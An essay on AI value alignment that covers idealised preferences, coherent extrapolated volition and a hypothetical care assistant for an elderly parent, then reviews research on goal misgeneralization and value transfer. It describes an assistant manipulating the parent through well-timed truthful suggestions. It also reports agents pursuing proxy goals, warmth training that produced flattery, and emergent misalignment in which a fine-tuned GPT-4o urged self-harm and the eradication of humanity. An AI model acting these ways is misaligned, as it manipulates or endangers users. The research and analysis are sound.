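Stuart Armstrong makes the same point with contraception. People once valued a bundle that included both sex and children. Contraception separated the two, and many people chose sex without children. Most now regard this as faithful to what people really valued, though some still disagree, and people surveyed beforehand would have given very mixed answers. Armstrong suspects that, in hindsight, people call whichever values survived a change the "true values". He grants that people have some skill at extending their values but doubts that their method would work all the way up to superintelligence.

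It is easier to tell moral progress from drift when the change follows the correction of a factual mistake. If an ancient Egyptian worshipped Ra because he believed Ra made the sun rise, astronomy removes his reason for worship without changing his values. Defenders of slavery often relied on false claims about the people they enslaved. But people before contraception already knew that sex led to children, so later generations had no factual error to correct, and we can't conclude from the facts alone that the later view of sex is the right extension of the earlier one.

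History also covers a limited range of conditions. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers whether human honesty and helpfulness depend on a balance of power, which would not exist between people and a superintelligent AI. Most people in the historical record needed their neighbours and could expect punishment for harming them. An AI that copied their conduct might adopt values that work only under those constraints.

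### Does the origin of a value count against it?

Evolutionary debunking arguments start from two claims: natural selection shaped some or all of people's values, and natural selection does not track moral truth. They conclude that the values it shaped are unjustified. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this reasoning with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but you no longer have any justification for it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill.

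Some of these arguments cast doubt only on particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that human beings matter more than other animals, so people can still use their other values to correct the suspect ones. Others apply to morality as a whole. The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate, which would explain why people have moral beliefs whether or not any of them are true. If all values are suspect, people have nothing left to correct them with. Even the decision to follow "whatever the true moral theory says" would rest on a value judgement that the argument calls into question.

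Someone who learns about the pill can ask a botanist, but people can check a moral belief only against other moral beliefs, which evolution presumably also influenced. This is especially a problem for philosophers who use evolution to discredit deontological intuitions but keep consequentialist ones.

Sharon Street, another philosopher, instead proposes that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, arguing that it would be an enormous coincidence if evolution had led people to moral facts that exist independently of those attitudes. Nobody worries that evolution has misled people about etiquette, because people's attitudes settle what good manners are. Dale and Saad warn that this view does not protect every value. Suppose what is right is whatever people would still endorse if they were fully informed and had reflected. Someone who believes wasting food is always wrong might give up the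 belief on learning how it evolved, in which case it would be false by their own standards.

An AI system might change its values after meeting a debunking argument, even an unsound one. Dale and Saad expect trouble if a capable system first comes across such arguments after training. Removing them from its training data would probably fail, because their premises are scattered through ordinary writing about evolution and knowledge, and a capable system could put them together. Training it to ignore the arguments would probably fail too, and training it to accept them all would soon leave it with values nobody intended. The remaining option is to train it to accept only the good ones, and the result would depend on how it generalises from the examples. It might correctly learn to give up prejudice against animals because that prejudice grew out of tribal loyalty, and then stop giving special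 importance to friends and family for the same reason.

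## Should an AI follow what people say, what they do or what they would endorse on reflection?

When the assistant asks the elderly parent how they like to spend their evenings, the parent says they want peace and quiet and a good book. This is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want. But the parent rarely opens a book and watches television until midnight. Watching television is a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices suggest they want. The parent also wrongly believes their daughter is too busy to visit. She would love to come to dinner, and stays away only because she thinks the parent would rather be alone. If the parent knew this and thought it over, they would want her to come twice a week. This is a reflectively endorsed preference, which is what a person would stand by if they had adequate information and had thought it through.

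Here the assistant can simply tell the parent about the daughter, and then what the parent says, does and would endorse may soon agree. The device that makes people blissfully content and uninterested in seeing anyone is a harder case. The parent has said that they just want to be happy, but also that family comes first. Asking the parent directly might not settle this, because the answer could depend on whether the assistant called the device a treatment for loneliness or a drug.

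The parent's choices are no clearer. Picking television over books every night may suggest a wish for easy pleasure, but the parent has never had the chance to accept or refuse anything like the device. Once they had tried it, they would keep choosing it because it would have removed their other wishes. If the assistant follows what the parent would endorse on reflection, it can at least ask of any option what they would decide if they knew and thought enough. But it isn't obvious whether knowing enough includes having tried the device.

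Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes. So an assistant that looks past what the parent says and does needs a further assumption about which wishes count.

### Wanting to want something

One candidate is people's desires about their own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires in 1971. He illustrated them with two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it, so their revealed preferences are the same. But the first hates the craving and wants to be free of it, while the second is glad to have it. The parent is like the first addict if they watch television every night but wish they wanted to read.

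Second-order desires are especially useful for judging the device, because the device changes what its user wants. A parent who has never imagined such a device may already have a firm view about becoming someone who doesn't care about their family. The assistant would have to ask the parent before they tried it, because afterwards they would be a willing addict.

It is less clear why a second-order desire should win when it conflicts with an ordinary one. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but both are desires, and Carlsmith asks what gives one authority over the other. Suppose a man is attracted to other men and wishes he weren't, because his upbringing taught him to be ashamed of it. His desires have the same structure as Harriet's, yet many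 people would say his wish is the mistake. They are judging the two wishes by their content or origin, and a rule that second-order desires always win would ignore both.

### Can economists purify preferences?

Economists usually measure people's welfare by how far they get what they prefer, and infer preferences from choices. But choices often change with details that seem irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. The median was $3.12 among students who chose between receiving the mug or money, and $7.12 among those who first received the mug and then decided whether to sell it back. The difference looks irrational because both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

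Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, a method called preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that the method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has given a psychological explanation of how that inner agent reasons.

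They illustrate the objection with Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this need not imply that either health or enjoyment matters more. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner can take whichever food is more prominent without error, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

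The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification and denies that it needs an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and always regrets it, he argues, we can tell that she would avoid the binges if she were fully rational, whatever goes on in her head. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. So the dispute is mainly about how many choices are clear mistakes like these.

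In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) gives a reason to expect a limit even if Hausman is right about the inner agent. Suppose someone wants a large flat, a short commute and nature nearby, and when comparing two flats prefers the one that is better in two of these three respects.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
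| E | Large | Long | Medium |

They prefer D to C, E to D and C to E, so their preferences are circular. To be consistent, they must change at least one of these preferences, but logic and their other desires may not determine which. Thoma argues that until they decide, there may be no fact about which flat is best for them, and that an economist who supplies a consistent ranking has added the economist's own judgement.

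People have had less chance to settle their preferences about options they have never faced, so the gaps there are probably larger. An assistant that reconciled the parent's conflicting remarks about happiness and family could end up making the decision about the device for the parent.

### The fully informed adviser

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines an adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and who makes no mistakes in choosing how to achieve his goals. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

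The adviser considers what he would want to want if he were about to step into Lonnie's place. He does not say what he wants for himself, because his needs are different. For instance, Lonnie needs more information, but the adviser already knows everything. Lonnie's circumstances, body and existing tastes stay fixed, including how unpleasant he would find the fluids. Only the adviser's knowledge and reasoning improve, along with any desires that change as a result.

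For Railton, facts about Lonnie's condition and tastes make the fluids good for him, not the adviser's approval. The same facts explain why a fully informed adviser would recommend the fluids. The account covers what is good for a person and leaves open what is morally right. Railton accepts that some people may by nature need unappealing things to flourish.

### Extrapolating humanity's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Yudkowsky extends idealisation from one person's good to the goal of a superintelligent AI. He proposed that the AI should start from the minds of everyone alive and work out what they would want after certain improvements.

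| Part of the formula | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | People have the relevant facts | Fred asks for box A, but would ask for box B if he knew that it held the diamond |
| "thought faster" | People have more time and mental power | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and would find a simpler way after another week |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Second-order desires reshape other desires | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody |
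| "had grown up farther together" | People influence one another as they develop | The AI models people's conversations, and does not imagine each person deciding alone in a padded cell |

Under the rest of the formula, the AI acts where the extrapolations converge and people's wishes agree. People's wishes also determine which of their desires it should extrapolate. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement is not decided by majority vote.

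Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation of someone's wishes can become unreliable. The extrapolation shows spread if the person might end up wanting any of several things, and muddle if their wishes contradict each other. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument before agreeing, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

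Uncertain extrapolations should count more as warnings than as instructions. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake today. By the same reasoning, the assistant should take it seriously if people's distant future selves would reject the device, but distrust their approval. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building such rules in from the start, because requiring broad agreement could make it too hard to replace a poor procedure with a better one.

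In this scheme almost nothing has to stay fixed. Lonnie-Plus takes Lonnie's tastes into account, but an extrapolated humanity could change its values and rewrite the procedure that extrapolates them. Yudkowsky intended the scheme only as a first step, to be used to find out what people would rather have in its place. If their wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should shut down safely rather than guess.

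He also warns people against doing this to each other. He says a helpful friend should stop at conclusions the other person would readily accept, because people are bad at extrapolating and too keen to interfere for somebody's own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but a system that learned from human judgements could have picked up both faults.

### Does the order of reflection matter?

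Carlsmith doubts that reflection would lead a person to a single set of values. The order in which someone reads books and has experiences may affect the values they end up with, even if they eventually read and experience everything. A simple model shows how. As before, w is the weight the parent gives to contentment as opposed to contact, and they would accept the device if w were more than 1/3. At present w is 0.3, so they would refuse. They are about to read a treatise in praise of pleasure, which will move w halfway to 1, and a novel about a close family, which will move w halfway to 0.

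| Order | w after the first book | w after the second | The device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatise, then novel | 0.65 | 0.325 | Refuse |
| Novel, then treatise | 0.15 | 0.575 | Accept |

The parent has the same information in both cases. Rereading the books in turn would not help, because the parent would accept the device after each reading of the treatise and refuse it after each reading of the novel. The order would not matter if the weight the parent gave each book did not depend on when they read it. How much real reflection depends on order is therefore a question about human psychology.

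Railton suggests that we could work out what a fully informed person would want by adding information in small steps, if the order doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if". He also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, which suggests that complete information might settle most desires. But people with similar beliefs often share an upbringing too, which could explain both similarities.

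People also start with different concerns. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a pattern in a mathematical simulation will die out. More knowledge might make their concerns more alike, but nothing guarantees it.

The best reply is that reflection can be useful even if it doesn't always lead to the same conclusion. Carlsmith points out that none of the people he could plausibly become would devote their resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Yudkowsky's later essay *What I Think, If Not Why* proposes combining all the states that humanity's reflection might reach, and acting on what has the most coherent support among them. If the parent would refuse the device after 95 out of 100 reasonable ways of thinking it over, the assistant has a good reason not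 to buy it. An even split would show that the parent's values don't yet settle the question. The numbers depend on which ways of thinking count as reasonable.

### Can one adviser compare whole lives?

To advise the parent, an ideal adviser has to compare a life with the device and a life without it. Knowing the facts about each life may not be enough, because how a life feels to the person living it is part of what makes it good or bad. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the ideal-adviser approach is unworkable.

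*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of the argument, distinguishes two ways the adviser might learn what different lives are like. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives will affect how it experiences the later ones. An adviser who remembers living in a city, for example, cannot experience a village as someone who has never left it does. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, it can experience each one without the influence of the others. But when its memories return, it will have verdicts from different points of view and no obvious way to choose between them.

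The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A fully informed version of that person might have changed so much that its advice no longer has any authority for them. Carlsmith illustrates the worry with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He says that this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The ordinary Joe cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

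Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, even though someone's ideals about the kind of person to be may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among a person's motives, so the adviser would take them into account. Including these ideals would keep the adviser closer to the person it advises, but would not make galaxy Joe any easier to understand.

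A good reply to Sobel is that the argument demands too much. Gwern notes that it requires an adviser who never errs, and that no method of moral judgement could meet this standard. One reader added that anyone can tell that a day reading a good book is better than a day being beaten up by angry baboons. An adviser who could rank only the clear cases would still be useful. In a 2006 thesis, Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to live a life to judge it, and thinks knowing enough facts about it would be sufficient.

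These replies work best for modest versions of the theory. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and argues that the informed version is more plausible than its critics claim. Telling the parent how previous users of the device have lived would help inform the parent's preference without requiring an adviser who has lived every life.

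### Experiences that change the judge

Even this modest approach may fail with the device. *Reply to Symposiasts* (L. A. Paul, 2019) discusses transformative experiences, which people cannot accurately imagine and evaluate in advance. Someone deciding whether to have one would normally ask what it would be like, but here they have no answer to rely on. Reports from users of the device might help, but what those users care about has also changed.

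Suppose that before using the device, the parent rates a life with it at −5 and their ordinary life at 7. Afterwards they would rate life with the device at 20. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people facing such choices give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. If the parent's present values get weight λ and their later values get the rest, the device scores

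−5λ + 20(1 − λ) = 20 − 25λ.

It beats the ordinary life if λ is less than 0.52. Both versions of the parent may be fully informed about what the device does, so they cannot work out what λ should be by getting more information.

One reply is that an ideal adviser would not share ordinary people's lack of imagination. Lonnie-Plus knows what dehydration will do to Lonnie, and an adviser with unlimited imagination could know what the device would do to the parent. But perhaps nobody can fully understand the device without undergoing its effects. Carlsmith considers a bliss-inducing machine whose users regularly come to see time in it as the highest good. If full information includes using the machine, the adviser may come to see it that way too.

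Railton anticipated a similar problem. Giving people information and new abilities may disturb the interests we are trying to measure, and he calls for a theory that would correct for the disturbance. But to build one, we would have to decide whether the machine's converts have suffered a distortion or gained an insight, which is the question the adviser was meant to answer.

### Who sets the conditions for good reflection?

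Theories of idealisation require conditions such as vivid imagination, calm and freedom from bias. Carlsmith asks why people should trust their calm judgments more than their passionate ones, and what could count as bias about values if there is no independent truth about them. The facts alone don't answer these questions. The parent's present attitudes might, but the parent may be torn between different ways of deciding, or may favour a bad one. Some people would choose a method that locked in their beliefs before they had learned much.

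The remaining option is to use whatever conditions people would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. A bad process can also produce people who approve of it, as when someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing.

*Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who questions the reason for idealising. People keep a watch's battery charged because they want the watch to show the real time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, if reflection detects facts about what is good for the parent, the parent has a reason to reflect under better conditions. If the verdict itself makes something good for the parent, it is harder to say why an informed verdict should replace their current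 one. Railton partly escapes this objection, because Lonnie-Plus's advice reflects facts about Lonnie. But if two equally informed versions of Lonnie gave different advice, those facts might not show whose advice to follow.

But conditions that depend on values need not be arbitrary. People who disagree about the best voting system can still unanimously reject one under which everybody loses, and almost everyone would rule out brainwashing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested idealising in small steps, each of which the previous self approves, starting with obvious improvements such as freedom from the threat of catastrophe. The reader conceded that even these steps involve value judgements, and that among groups the early steps can shift the balance of power.

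Carlsmith concludes that no ideal self has final authority. A friend was distressed to think that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. People can treat their many possible selves as advisers and choose which to listen to. This view is attractive for a person, but it gives an AI system less guidance. The assistant could describe what several possible versions of the parent would say about the device, but the parent would still have to choose among them.

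### Why not stay with present preferences?

Developers might respond to these difficulties by making an AI system loyal to people's present preferences, including their wish not to be tricked or pressured, but Armstrong argues that this would not be enough. People will form preferences about many future situations only when those situations arise. A capable system could influence which preferences they form, in ways that people currently have no concept for. Loyalty to present preferences alone would not rule out these methods, because they would not count as pressure by present standards.

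For example, the parent may have told the assistant never to lie, threaten or nag. The assistant discovers that the parent is unusually open to new gadgets in the hour after a cancelled visit, if certain music is playing. It mentions the device only at such times, and everything it says is true. The parent buys the device and never regrets it.

A ban on all pressure would go too far. Armstrong points out that a parent whose child was about to die would want the system to tell them what to do, even if it had no time to explain. But they would not want it to have created the emergency, or to have let the danger grow when it could have acted sooner. Deciding which kinds of pressure are acceptable therefore involves many of a person's other values.

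Armstrong is right that any list of forbidden methods will have gaps, but present preferences can also be general enough to cover methods that nobody has thought of. The parent may already wish that nobody would influence them in ways they would resent if they understood what was happening. To follow that wish, the assistant would have to work out what the parent would resent on reflection, so it would still rely on idealised preferences. It would also have to use the parent's preferences from before the purchase, because afterwards they would resent nothing.

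### Relying less on an ideal endpoint

The objections to idealisation are strongest against large extrapolations. Telling Lonnie that he is dehydrated changes one belief, and he would agree at once that the milk was a mistake. An assistant can usually act on corrections like that. For bigger questions, several approaches leave more of the reflection to actual people.

One of them is reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person compares their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revises either until they fit together. Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and he would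 give up the last. Similarly, the assistant could point out to the parent that "I just want to be happy" conflicts with their horror of the device, and let them decide which to revise.

Reflective equilibrium doesn't require anyone to imagine a perfect adviser. But it leaves open how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition, and moral intuitions are often rules of thumb that fail in new conditions. Carlsmith notes that scientists can justify preferring simple theories by pointing to their record of being true, while ethics has no independent record to check. Two careful people could therefore reach different equilibria, and so could one person on different occasions.

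In a real discussion, people hear each other's objections and can develop their views together, which Yudkowsky's formula would have an AI predict. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an AI mediator that drafted statements of a group's common ground and revised them after criticism. Participants in the UK tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. This shows that AI can help people agree on political questions they already understand. It is weaker evidence that they would judge an unfamiliar technology well, since a group can also agree on a mistake, and whoever designs the discussion influences its direction.

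*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects the assumption that an AI system's task is to satisfy preferences. It proposes that each system follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. A human carer, for instance, is not supposed to isolate a patient from their family or profit from what the patient buys. An assistant bound by similar norms would not need to work out the parent's ideal values before declining to push the device. Such norms also suit people who disagree about what makes a life good, because they can still agree on what a carer may do.

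But people developed the norms for carers when all carers were human, and a human carer cannot test a thousand ways of phrasing a suggestion. Someone has to extend those norms to an AI carer that can, so role norms reduce the value generalisation an AI system has to do but do not remove it.

Most alignment research has not taken this approach. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They warn that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. They also note that developers increasingly replace human judges with AI-generated data and AI judges, which could leave people fewer ways to contest the values a system learns.

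In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman ask people for the values behind their choices. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult situation and tries to identify what they think is important to pay attention to. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser. The answers form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to the ones people consider wiser in that situation.

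They tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including what to say to someone considering an abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share considered the final graph fair, even if their own value was not ranked highest. These figures suggest that people liked the process, but they don't show whether the graph would predict people's judgements about something new. A more direct test would be to collect people's values first, introduce an unfamiliar option, and check whether the values predicted the verdict people reached after careful discussion.

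Knowing why someone made a choice can help when a record of their choices cannot. If the parent explains that they enjoy family visits because their grandchildren need them, the assistant can tell that the device lacks what they enjoy about the visits. A robot pet that became distressed when the parent ignored it would be harder to judge, because the parent may never have considered whether it matters who, or what, needs them.

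## What do trained AI systems pursue when a value and its usual cues come apart?

The parent can explain why they enjoy family visits, but a system that learns from rewards receives only a score, which is consistent with every goal that would have earned it.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

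During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier, and going right doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin. They also considered whether the agent was heading for the wall, but further tests supported "go right". The agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence.

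When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In a similar experiment with mazes, they trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Even when they varied the cheese's position within a small region around that corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide. It stopped only when the region was quite large.

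An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to an end. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though the spare keys were useless.

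### How earlier training affects later goals

The CoinRun agent had one goal throughout its training, whereas language models go through several stages that reward different things. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of such sequences on agents in small mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of it to reach a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing each pair in a maze 100 times and recording which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had pursued before.

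Training didn't reward consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. They assumed that a larger difference in scores makes the choice more reliable, as Skalse and colleagues did for people's comparisons. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. After they excluded near-ties, 89.73% of the predictions correctly identified the object that the agent chose more often. The agents therefore behaved as if they had a fairly consistent ranking of objects, including unfamiliar ones.

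Shape usually influenced the rankings more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects, because diamonds had less influence than crosses. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the type of neural network they used, which earlier research had found to favour shape when classifying images.

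*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had found the opposite. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both teams trained agents on images of mazes with the same learning algorithm, so we can't assume that agents generally favour shape over colour. The result seems to depend on how easily the network detects the particular shapes and colours.

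Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained to pursue a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young explain such effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In this model, training raises the goal object's value until it reaches a fixed level, and more noticeable features receive a larger share of the increase.

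Suppose the fixed level is 3, red and diamond gain value equally fast, and cross gains it twice as fast as red.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 1.5 each. A red cross therefore starts the second stage worth 1.5, so training adds only 1.5 more, of which red gets 0.5 and cross gets 1. The cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Similarly, when two of the agents' goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the new feature gained less, so reversing the order of the stages could change the result.

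In the full model, training on one feature can also affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, and its error in predicting agents with two stages was about half that of random guessing. The predictions were much worse when the model left out the first stage, but only slightly worse when it left out just the order of the stages, so order explains a fairly small part of the differences between agents.

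The experiment used one type of network, one training run per agent and at most two stages. Language models are very different, but *Alignment Pretraining* found that some influence of early training survives in them too. Developers who add good values late in training should not assume that those values replace what the model learned earlier.

### Does a language model infer the value or the style?

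Language models can also pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, without further training. Suppose a healthcare assistant sees someone repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when the wait is longer. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. The assistant could infer that the person wants a say in their treatment, or that they want a family doctor.

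Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this example in *Deep Value Benchmark* to introduce a test of which kind of inference models make. They first tied a value to a superficial feature, so that both predicted a user's choices perfectly, and then separated the two. In the simplified example below, a user chooses between AI tools.

| Stage | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal style (always chosen) | Corrects past errors, informal style |
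| Test question | Avoids harm, informal style | Corrects past errors, formal style |

A model that predicts the user will choose the harm-avoiding tool has followed the value. If it predicts the other tool, it has followed the style, even though that tool represents the value the user always rejected.

The researchers used eleven values. Six were moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as fairness and keeping promises, and five were social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. They combined these with 20 superficial preferences and eight settings, including healthcare, finance and law, to make 400 combinations. They tested each combination with 5, 20 and 40 examples, asking ten questions each time, and put the resulting 12,000 questions to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

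On average, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Individual models ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The models followed tradition 51% of the time, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42% of the time, and the other values less often.

Extra examples barely changed the rate, which was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 40. We should expect this, because every example fits both explanations equally well. The test therefore measures which explanation a model assumes when the evidence favours neither. Someone who has chosen the formal tool 40 times may really care about formality, so a prediction based on style is not necessarily a mistake.

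Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. But even when they removed the ambiguity about the task by explicitly telling the models to generalise the underlying value, the average rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the superficial features. The models did well when told which values the options represented, so their main difficulty seems to be inferring a value from a series of choices.

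People might also find it difficult to infer a value from ambiguous examples. In one check, people identified which option represented which value with 98% accuracy. In another, people who already knew a user's values predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. Neither check tested inference from ambiguous examples, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30%.

The benchmark also has models predict what a user will choose, and a model might behave differently when it has to act. It could predict that someone will pick the formal tool but still refuse to do anything harmful itself. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

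### Which values change together?

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training on one value changes a model's own responses. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They trained separate copies of four open models on each of 49 of these values, and measured how each copy's behaviour changed on all 66. The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted, and another AI model scored the responses.

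Let a be a model's average score on some value before training, where 1 is perfect, and a′ its score after training on a different value. The transfer score is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

For example, suppose a model scores 0.6 on honest feedback, then 0.7 after training to avoid a preachy tone. It gained 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, so the transfer score is 0.25. If it had instead dropped to 0.45, it would have lost 0.15 of its original 0.6, and the transfer score would be −0.25.

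Training improved the intended value by an average of 26% to 42% of the possible improvement, depending on the model and training method, but it also changed other values considerably. In one set of copies, the intended value improved by an average of 0.33, while other values changed by an average of 0.18 in either direction. In the worst case, the transfer score was −0.79, meaning that training on one value removed most of the model's adherence to another.

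Developers would like to predict such effects without training dozens of models, but the similarity of the values' written descriptions is a poor predictor of which values will change together. Liu and colleagues measured this similarity with standard software and found a correlation of only 0.05 with the transfer scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

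Comparing activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, predicted transfer better. For each value, the researchers had a model write responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, then took the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of response. This gives each value a direction inside the model, and they used the similarity between two values' directions to predict transfer. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible was about 0.89, because each pair of values has a single similarity score, but transfer may be stronger one way than the other. For example, honesty might affect tact more than tact affects honesty.

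A correlation of 0.45 is useful for choosing which combinations to test first, but too low to show that a particular combination is safe. The researchers also trained models on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated a model's values into the conversation and tested whether the model would go back to them. Models did so more reliably when the values in the set had similar directions.

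The pattern of side effects was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.76, but it depended more on the training method than on the model. Correlations were 0.87 to 0.94 when two models learned from the same kind of data, either comparisons between responses or examples to imitate. They were 0.58 to 0.69 when the kinds of data differed, even for two copies of the same model. Knowing which value a developer trained is therefore not enough to predict the side effects.

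Training a model to show a good trait can have bad side effects. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them flatter users more and get more facts wrong.

### When narrow bad training spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely, the effect is called emergent misalignment.

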